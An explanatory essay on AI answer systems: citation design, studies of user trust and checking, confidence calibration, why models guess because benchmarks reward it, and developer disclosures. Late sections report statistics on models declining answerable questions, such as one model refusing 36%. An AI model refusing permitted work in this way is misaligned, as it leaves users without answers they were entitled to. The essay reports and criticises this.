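A retrieval trace could show which sources a system considered and which it left out. Strauss and colleagues propose that every system record a stable identifier and a relevance score for each page it retrieves, and keep both with the final answer. They say existing monitoring software can do this. Outsiders could then see which pages the system retrieved, which ones the answer cited, and whether it left out any with high scores. If DW's page had a high score but no citation, a critic would know to look at the steps after the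 search. If the page was missing from the trace, the problem would lie in the search queries, the index or the ranking.

Page identifiers and scores, like OpenAI's list of addresses, wouldn't show which passages reached the model, so a trace would need to include the passages too. Even then, a critic would have to remove a passage and run the model again to learn whether it had affected the answer.

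The operator also decides what goes into the trace. The data Jiang and colleagues collected from ChatGPT's website had no search queries for 261 of the 1,600 runs with ChatGPT 5.3 Instant. A critic who receives a trace therefore needs a way to check that it is complete, such as comparing it with the operator's internal logs.

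## Do people check sources, and do sources make their trust more accurate?

Links to sources could help people believe right answers and doubt wrong ones, as designers hope, or they could make people believe every answer a little more, including the wrong ones. Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes by asking people how much they trust a system.

### Trusting more and judging better

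Stated trust is how much people say they trust an answer when a researcher asks. Reliance is what they do with the answer, such as repeating it or acting on it. Their reliance is accurate if they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This table uses invented figures to show how a design can change reliance without making it more accurate.

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
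|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Links that only reassure | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Links that people use to check | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| A general warning | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

The gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones shows how well they tell the two apart. Reassuring links raise both rates and a general warning lowers both, but neither changes the gap.

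A design can change how often people decide correctly even if it doesn't change the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, reassuring links raise the share of correct decisions from 66% to 72%, because people accept more answers and most answers are right. But people also accept 12 wrong answers out of every 100 answers they see, instead of 10. Whether the links are worth adding depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

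### Do bad links raise trust too?

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. One group saw the plain answers. Four groups saw the same text with either links, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users, or an introduction to how AI search works. A sixth group saw it presented as an ordinary search result. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale. Each answer's trust score was the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

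Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are small, since individual trust ratings typically varied by more than a point.

For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a second version with one bad link, which was a broken address in five answers and a working but irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the links group saw a random mixture of the two versions. This comparison is close to the test of warranted trust suggested earlier. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

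Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because they changed only one link per answer. The result is also more certain for broken links than for irrelevant ones. The 95% confidence interval for irrelevant links runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, which is wide enough that an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having links.

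The other two answers needed no tampering, because Google's references for them were already faulty. One of these answers, about how governments fight inflation, included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still significantly raised trust in this answer. They had a significant effect on only three of the nine topics, so chance may partly explain the result, but a bad source seems to have made people trust a wrong answer more here.

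### Random citations

Ding and colleagues made bad citations easier to discover. Their 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own, which GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. For some participants, software searched Google for pages related to the answer and cited one or five of them with small numbers. Hovering over a number showed the page's web address. For other participants, the numbers showed addresses from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might have a link about cooking.

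On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust by about 0.13 points.

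Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, which is surprising because they hovered over a citation in only about 10% of cited answers. In the rest, random and valid citations looked identical. For checking to explain the 0.27-point difference in average trust, random citations would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by nearly 3 points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, only about half a point below cited answers as a whole. Ding and colleagues also found no sign that participants who had discovered a random citation trusted later answers less.

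Chance differences between the groups probably explain part of the result. The published analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The claim that random citations do better than no citations is also weakly supported, because the paper tests it directly only for checked answers and finds no significant difference there.

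The two studies appear to disagree about whether bad links lower trust. One reason could be that Ding and colleagues replaced every citation and let participants see the address by hovering over it, while Li and Aral replaced one link, and participants had to click a broken link to find out it was broken. But if the difference in trust between valid and random citations was partly due to chance, the studies disagree less than they appear to.

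Ding and colleagues report that trust was lower when participants checked a citation, which fits the philosophical idea that trusting means not monitoring. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Some people who tend to check may also give lower ratings in general, or participants may have found a bad citation when they checked. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to require a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the citations before giving a rating.

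### What people say about checking, and what they do

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI. Several of the researchers worked at Meta. In the May 2025 survey, 947 people said they verified chatbot answers some but not all of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

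*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults conducted in the same month. The researchers came from Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. They asked people who were familiar with generative AI whether they checked its results. Of the 890 who gave usable replies, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did.

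In one survey, 13% of people said they "always" check, compared with 1.4% in the other. The samples differed, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online or reviewing the AI's sources. Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words, which makes it easy to say they always check.

Observed checking is much rarer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and to judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are far too few to rank the products, but they opened few sources even though they had been asked to judge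 accuracy.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | People who said they verified answers, by any of seven methods | 94.7% sometimes, 1.4% always |
| Kelley and colleagues | People who said they checked, in their own words | 75% at least sometimes, 13% always |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants who hovered over at least one citation in ten answers | 42% |
| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers in which someone hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
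| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for the most-clicked product | About 12% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys count people and most of the observations count answers or links. Someone who reads 30 answers a month and checks one in ten at random has a 96% chance of checking at least one that month. That person can truthfully say they "sometimes" check, even though they leave nine answers in ten unchecked.

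Some people check answers more than others. In Ding and colleagues' study, 42% of participants checked at least one of their ten answers. If every participant had been equally likely to check each answer, about 64% would have checked at least one.

Tracking mouse movements also misses some checks. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common way to check was to look for more information online, and some people ask a friend or an expert. But counting hovers overstates how many people read the source, because a hover shows only an address. In Li and Aral's experiment, links added about six seconds per answer on average, so some participants may have read a page carefully, but most can't have done so for most answers.

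In all these studies, the answers had no consequences for participants. People might check more before they take a drug or send a report to a client. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can experiment with designs on real searches, and that the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### Why people skip the check

People gave Kelley and colleagues fairly sensible reasons for checking AI answers and for not checking them. They checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes, the task mattered, or they would look foolish if they passed on an error. They didn't check when they were using AI for entertainment or thought the answers were usually right. Some said checking would defeat the purpose, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

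This can be put as a rough rule. A check is worth making if

p × d × h > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, h is the harm the mistake would do and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes two minutes, one answer in ten is wrong, and a check reveals half the mistakes. The check is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cause more than 40 minutes' worth of trouble. A wrong date for the opening of the Eiffel Tower seldom would, but a wrong drug dose could do far more harm than that.

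The rule works only if people can estimate p, and some seem to judge it by how the answer looks. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 99 of the 890 people said they checked when a result looked suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they knew. The researchers warn that these people may miss subtle mistakes.

The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that people can tell right chatbot answers from wrong ones slightly, but hardly well enough to decide which to check. In June 2025 each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong. The wrong answers were to water a snake plant every day, to multiply force by mass to find an acceleration, or to start the blood-pressure drug labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. On a 5-point scale of accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63.

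People may not realise this. In the separate survey, 95.4% of respondents said they were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of AI answers.

Experience can make the problem worse. One person in Kelley and colleagues' study said they had checked at first but had since become more trusting. That is reasonable if the trust rests on answers the person checked. But a year of unchecked answers that looked right is weak evidence, because any errors the person missed would also have looked right.

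### How people react to displays of confidence

A system can also try to show users which answers or statements need checking. Li and Aral tested this by marking statements orange when they had found conflicting evidence online and green when there was a valid reference. They chose the statements by hand, so the experiment tests how people react to the colours, not whether a product can place them correctly. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours.

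The paper says that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But no group saw green on its own. If about half the answers had only orange, the published averages suggest that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colours together made almost no difference. People seem to have become less trusting when they saw only orange warnings.

Lower trust may have been the right response, because the orange statements were disputed. But participants rated the answer as a whole, so it's unclear whether they doubted only the orange statements.

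An experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) did measure reliance, and Warren and colleagues report that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. That resembles the effect of the general warning in the invented table, although the gap may have improved somewhat if people rejected more wrong answers than right ones. In work by Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), which Warren and colleagues also describe, highlighting statements by their factuality raised trust and made answers easier to validate. The effect of highlighting on trust therefore seems to depend on what the highlighting marks.

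People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. If a system reports 85% confidence, people who read that as the chance of being right have a reason to check important answers, while people who think the AI has already double-checked have a reason not to.

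Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but in the later experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any display. Asking people which design they like is therefore a poor way to find out how it will affect their trust. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since the display could still help people judge answers.

In the experiment, whether the display showed high or low confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Showing high confidence still raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, which is about the same as the difference in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers.

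The two effects seem to add up. If so, placing the labels correctly would roughly double the difference in how accurate right and wrong answers look, to about 0.3 points, while reversing them would make right and wrong answers look equally accurate. Confidence labels can therefore help if the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong, but even perfect labels would have helped only modestly here. Participants saw one static screenshot and had no decision to make, which may have weakened the effect.

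The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence display, trust fell by 1.4 points on the 5-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. After this feedback, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. Users of a real system rarely get such clear feedback, so they may never revise their first impression.

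### Which designs help people tell right from wrong?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured both how much people trusted answers and whether they relied on right and wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, as did the links that people use to check in the invented table. Explanations mostly reassured people, since they increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. But inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce overreliance, which makes sense because a reader can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge.

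Warren and colleagues report that participants who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still accepted some wrong answers. If participants chose whether to check, part of that advantage may come from differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

Links probably helped in Kim and colleagues' study because people had to find the right answer, and a source could help them do it. Li and Aral, who found little sign that people noticed bad links, asked only for ratings, which participants could give without opening anything. Links probably help most when people have a reason to use them, so a medical site might benefit more than a trivia app with identical links.

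How sources are presented may also matter. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a study of source design, argues that sources need to be visible and easy to use, not merely present. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) notes a lack of controlled evidence on how particular formats, such as cards that appear when the user hovers over a citation, affect users.

Showing excerpts inside the answer may help people use sources. Interviewees told Warren and colleagues that they preferred excerpts and dropdown panels because these took less effort than opening a page. The same paper cites a fact-checking experiment in which showing evidence in dropdowns made people engage more with the sources. More engagement should help, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more correct decisions.

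A simple calculation shows how much could be gained. Suppose readers accept every answer unless they open its source and find that it doesn't support the answer. If they open a share o of the sources, the gap between right and wrong answers accepted is

gap = o × (w − r)

where w is the share of wrong answers whose source fails to support them, and r is the share of right answers whose source fails to support them. If readers open 10% of sources, w is 60% and r is 10%, the gap is only 5 points. If an excerpt in the answer led them to examine 50%, the gap would rise to 25 points.

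Better citations would help too. If r rose to 30% because the system attached bad links to true statements, the gap at a 10% checking rate would fall from 5 points to 3. If every wrong answer linked to a page that repeated its mistake, as with the EBSCO date, w would be zero and opening the source would not help.

Other designs seem mainly to raise or lower trust rather than make it more accurate. Li and Aral added a line saying what percentage of users had found the information helpful, using percentages they had generated at random. Trust scores were 0.21 points higher when the percentage was high than when it was low. That difference was about ten times the estimated effect of a bad link, even though only the link could have helped people judge the answer.

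The introduction to how AI search works did not significantly change average trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. This is a questionable benefit because the introduction contained no information about whether a particular answer was right.

Reminders to check AI answers have not been shown to make people check them. Kelley and colleagues asked people to mark phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices, but did not test whether any of the wording made them check. People preferred advice to double-check the results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and the researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings. That advice may be right, though it also suits Google's interest in not repeatedly telling customers that its products make mistakes. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check quickly, which a reminder alone doesn't explain.

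## Can the system tell users when it is likely to be wrong?

A confidence label helps readers only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Warren and colleagues chose the labels in their experiment, but a working system has to estimate its chance of error before anyone has checked the answer.

### What calibration measures and what it hides

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

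To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a system's 100 most confident answers have a gap of 20 points. It also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence, and 180 of them are right, so that group has no gap. The error for all 400 answers is only 5 points, even though the most confident answers are off by 20.

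A good average can also hide failure on one topic. Here is an invented example in which a system states 80% confidence every time:

| Topic | Answers | Right | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous buildings | 80 | 76 (95%) | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Drug doses | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80% | 60 points too high |
| Both | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80% | None |

The calibration error is zero, but four out of five answers about drug doses are wrong. The label is also the same for every answer, so it can't help readers decide what to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

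A follow-up by the same team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives a more extreme example. A model that gets every answer wrong and gives each one 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but most users would rather it gave no answer.

### Signals from the model

**Token probabilities.** A model computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. A low result may mean that the probability was split between different facts, or only between different phrasings of the same fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which split the probability three ways even if no other city is a likely answer.

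**Stated confidence.** Users of any product can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's token probabilities or its accuracy. By mid-2025, most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had calibration errors above 70%. No reported model had reached 30% accuracy, so the models with these errors must often have stated high confidence in wrong answers.

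Different answers to the same question can be a sign that a model is guessing, because it may guess differently the next time. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude gave the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, but a user who saw any two of these answers would have had reason to doubt both.

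In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
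|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but also removed some right ones. It removed only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which declined about a third of the questions even without the check. The remaining mistakes were presumably ones the model made twice.

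**Semantic entropy.** Farquhar and colleagues developed a finer measure of agreement in 2024:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times.
2. Group answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the version that needs only the text of the answers, the measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers say that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 15 May, H is 0. If seven say 15 May and three say 31 March, H is 0.88, and an even split gives 1.

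Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on models that are now old, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure based on the probabilities of exact wordings. Another method, which showed the model its answer beside some alternatives and measured the probability it gave to "True", scored 0.698.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

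The method's main limit is that it detects only arbitrary mistakes, which change from one attempt to the next. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Sebastian Farquhar said in a press release from the University of Oxford (2024). The approach is still useful. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which adjusts the hedging words in answers, found that semantic uncertainty improved calibration more than the other signals it tested.

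A probe is a small program that reads the model's internal numbers and predicts whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked, so it could learn to recognise some consistent mistakes, which repeated sampling can't do. But the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.687, and it did worse on types of question that were missing from its training. Outsiders can use probes only on open models, because other models don't give them access to the internal numbers. The advantage of probes is that they take less computation than sampling ten answers. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes "semantic entropy probes", which an Oxford team built to reduce that computation.

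### Mistakes copied from a source

Suppose a search returns EBSCO's page on the Eiffel Tower but not DW's. The model could give "31 March" a high probability, state 95% confidence and repeat the date ten times, so semantic entropy would be zero. A probe might not help either, since the model would be copying its source correctly. These signals mostly detect uncertainty between answers, so they can miss an error that comes from a single clear but mistaken source.

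Repeating the search as well as the answer gives a better chance of catching the mistake. If one search in three returned DW's page and the model then gave the May date, the chance that none of five independent attempts would give that date is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. But if most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, more searches will make the wrong answer look better supported.

Mistakes in training data cause a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues note that models can reproduce errors from the text they learned from. A model that has learned such an error firmly will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

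### Why models guess instead of declining

A system that can detect its own uncertainty could simply decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues offer two reasons why models so often guess.

One reason is that models first learn from text. They learn regular patterns, such as spelling, very well, but they poorly learn facts that appear only once, and they can't learn a birthday that the text never mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

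*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses "calibrated" to describe the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it reports to users. A system with accurate confidence labels doesn't have to invent facts, because it can decline to answer.

The other reason is how developers test models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so a model that guesses has an advantage.

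*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) shows the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA. The last column is the right answers minus the wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem with SimpleQA. *Introducing SimpleQA* says an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can while giving as few wrong answers as it can. But developers often report only accuracy.

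### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and including the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. This simplifies to p > t, meaning the chance of being right must exceed the threshold. The table shows the result for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

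| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The first version of the 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The 2026 paper has the correct figure.

The rule lets a tester match the penalty to the stakes. A question about a drug dose calls for a higher threshold than might suit a pub quiz. A score below zero also indicates overconfidence, because a model that declined every question would score zero. In the February 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the agreement check, even though the prompt explained the scoring. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to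 avoid negative scores.

That result suggests that telling a model the rule isn't enough. It may also need training on tests that use the rule, or better signals of when it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues show convincingly that common tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in current products comes from those tests. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and it attributes much of the guessing to tests that the whole field uses. But a developer can already penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public leaderboards reward.

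### How well do current models decline?

Declining too often is also a fault, so a fair test needs to count useful and needless refusals separately. In a separate run on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and declined 63.2%. When they told it to always make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% but answered just 21.8% correctly. Apparently fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so declining had usually been the better choice.

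*KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of its questions, and argues that this limits their usefulness. But its results also show that declining can reduce wrong answers. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a correct description for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined more of the rest, so it gave wrong descriptions for 30.0% of all questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. The paper suggests that models should tell users where to find reliable information when they decline.

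*Know2Guess* (2026) measures how often small open models decline questions they should decline, and how often they decline answerable ones. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of the answerable ones, so a model can be cautious without refusing constantly. However, it answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly.

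### Does search make confidence more accurate?

Most of these tests measured what models remember. Search should help, but it doesn't remove the reward for guessing when the search fails, and it adds new sources of misplaced confidence. *NOVA* (2026) sorts retrieved passages into four kinds: those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and irrelevant ones. EBSCO's page on the Eiffel Tower is probably of the second kind, but a model without other evidence couldn't tell it from the first.

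*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated, meaning their confidence closely matched their accuracy, when the retrieved text included a supporting document. When no document supported the answer, calibration worsened. Accuracy generally fell, and confidence became more spread out rather than simply rising. If there was already one supporting document, adding more unhelpful ones made no significant difference.

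Commercial products may be more prone to overconfidence. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to state their confidence with and without web search. With search, all four answered more questions about older facts correctly, but Kale reports that they also became more overconfident. The paper's current version reports tests from August 2026.

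Kale's calibration figures are inconsistent, however. GPT-5-mini got 84.6% of answers right with search, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by only 15.4 points on average. Kale reports a calibration error of 27 points. His conclusion may still be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

Kale's test of current facts is more useful. He asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who now runs a company. The models got 61–71% right. They didn't search for 6–12.5% of the questions, and necessarily got those wrong. So when a model answers a question about current facts without searching, that is a clearer warning than any confidence percentage it gives.

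*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on questions that have an answer but made models less likely to decline to answer those that don't. Models declined more appropriately when the retrieved text included evidence against an answer. Web searches may seldom find such evidence, because people rarely publish pages saying that something is unknown.

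Good evidence can greatly improve a system's judgments of confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether models could assign scientific claims the same level of confidence that experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct for 48.7% of claims without search and 89.3% with it. However, this task differs from estimating its own chance of error, and the search may sometimes have found the experts' verdict on the claim. Confidence also seems to become less reliable when the search finds nothing useful, which is when readers most need it.

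### A general warning or an error rate?

Many products carry a warning that they "can make mistakes". The warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one more than another. An error rate for a topic is more useful because it helps users estimate the chance that an answer is wrong and decide whether checking it is worth the time. If a system got 1% of questions about famous buildings wrong and 8% of questions about drug doses, users would know to check its answers about doses more carefully.

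Some tests already compare a model's reliability across fields. One of them, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalises wrong guesses and, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, that rate would be 33% for GPT-5-mini (26 out of 78) and 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76).

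These rates can't simply go on an answer system's label. *AA-Omniscience* tests what a model can recall without search, while most answer systems search. Its questions also come from an automatic generator, not from users. "Health" is a broad heading, so a good score could hide bad answers about drug doses, just as the average in the first table can.

A useful statement of limits would be much more specific. Here is an invented one:

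In September 2026, two pharmacists checked how the system, with search on, answered 500 questions about adult drug doses drawn at random from real use. The system declined to answer 60. Of the 440 answers it gave, 35 were wrong (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6–11%). Of those wrong answers, 20 were labeled "high confidence", and 15 repeated an error in a cited source.

The date matters because the system may have changed since the test. The random sample makes the rate relevant to what people ask, and the number of refusals shows whether the system achieved that rate by avoiding hard questions. The last sentence may be the most valuable because it shows how often the confidence label and the cited source would have failed to reveal a mistake. The statement would be stronger if it also gave the number of right answers with the same label. If 380 of the 405 right answers also had "high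 confidence", 5% of the answers with that label were wrong, so a careful reader would still check a dose before taking it.

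## What do developers disclose, and can outsiders check it?

The invented statement about drug doses would help readers only if they had reason to believe it. When a developer publishes an error rate, a system prompt or a change log, it is making a claim about its own product. Outsiders need to check that claim against the system people use before relying on it, and in late 2026 they can seldom do so fully.

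| Disclosure | Who publishes it | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic, in part; xAI, with no update to its prompt repository since November 2025 | That some published lines reach the model, but not that the text is complete |
| Rules of behaviour | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | Whether answers follow the rules in tests |
| System cards | Most large developers | Some test results, if the developer also publishes the questions and method |
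| Model version and change log | Several developers for their APIs, with less detail for apps | That behaviour changed, but seldom why |
| Index and ranking criteria | No major answer product in detail | Which pages come back for a given question |
| Content licensing deals | Some companies announce deals, but seldom the terms | That a deal exists |

### Rules, cards, logs and contracts

Rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a company wants its models to act. If a rule requires the model to admit uncertainty, a critic can ask it unanswerable questions and count how often it does. A poor result would mean the model falls short of the company's aim, but the company could still have stated that aim honestly.

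System cards report how a new model performed in tests of its abilities and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies report many such tests but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score could partly reflect questions the model had already seen. A model's system card also leaves out much of what an answer product adds, such as its search index and domain filters.

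Users should be able to learn from change logs when an earlier test of a system no longer applies. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list dated changes to its API and developer tools. Its separate *Release notes* cover the Claude apps, and recent entries describe features such as a note-taker for Google Meet calls. These app notes may not show whether Claude now chooses sources differently.

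An outsider can look for unannounced changes by repeating the same questions, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15%. An outsider using separate random samples would have to grade nearly 700 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to collect the first sample before knowing that an update was coming.

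Licensing deals could affect an answer by adding a publisher's articles to the training data or by making them available to the search. Wan and colleagues note that developers have licensed material from news publishers and online platforms, but that little is known about the contracts, including the total cost and what individual writers receive. A critic who finds that a product often cites a licensed publisher can't tell whether the reason is the contract or the quality of the articles.

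Ranking criteria are hard to check when a company says as little about them as OpenAI does. xAI has shown that ranking code can be public by publishing the algorithm that arranges posts in X's For You feed, but that code doesn't show which web pages Grok uses in an answer.

In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to make X's entire codebase open source, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. In September, none of the nine repositories on xAI's GitHub page appeared to be that codebase, although X could publish it elsewhere.

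### What Anthropic's prompts reveal

System prompts are the best test of whether disclosure works, because two companies have published theirs and critics have studied the results. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its user-facing chat systems. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, so readers can compare versions.

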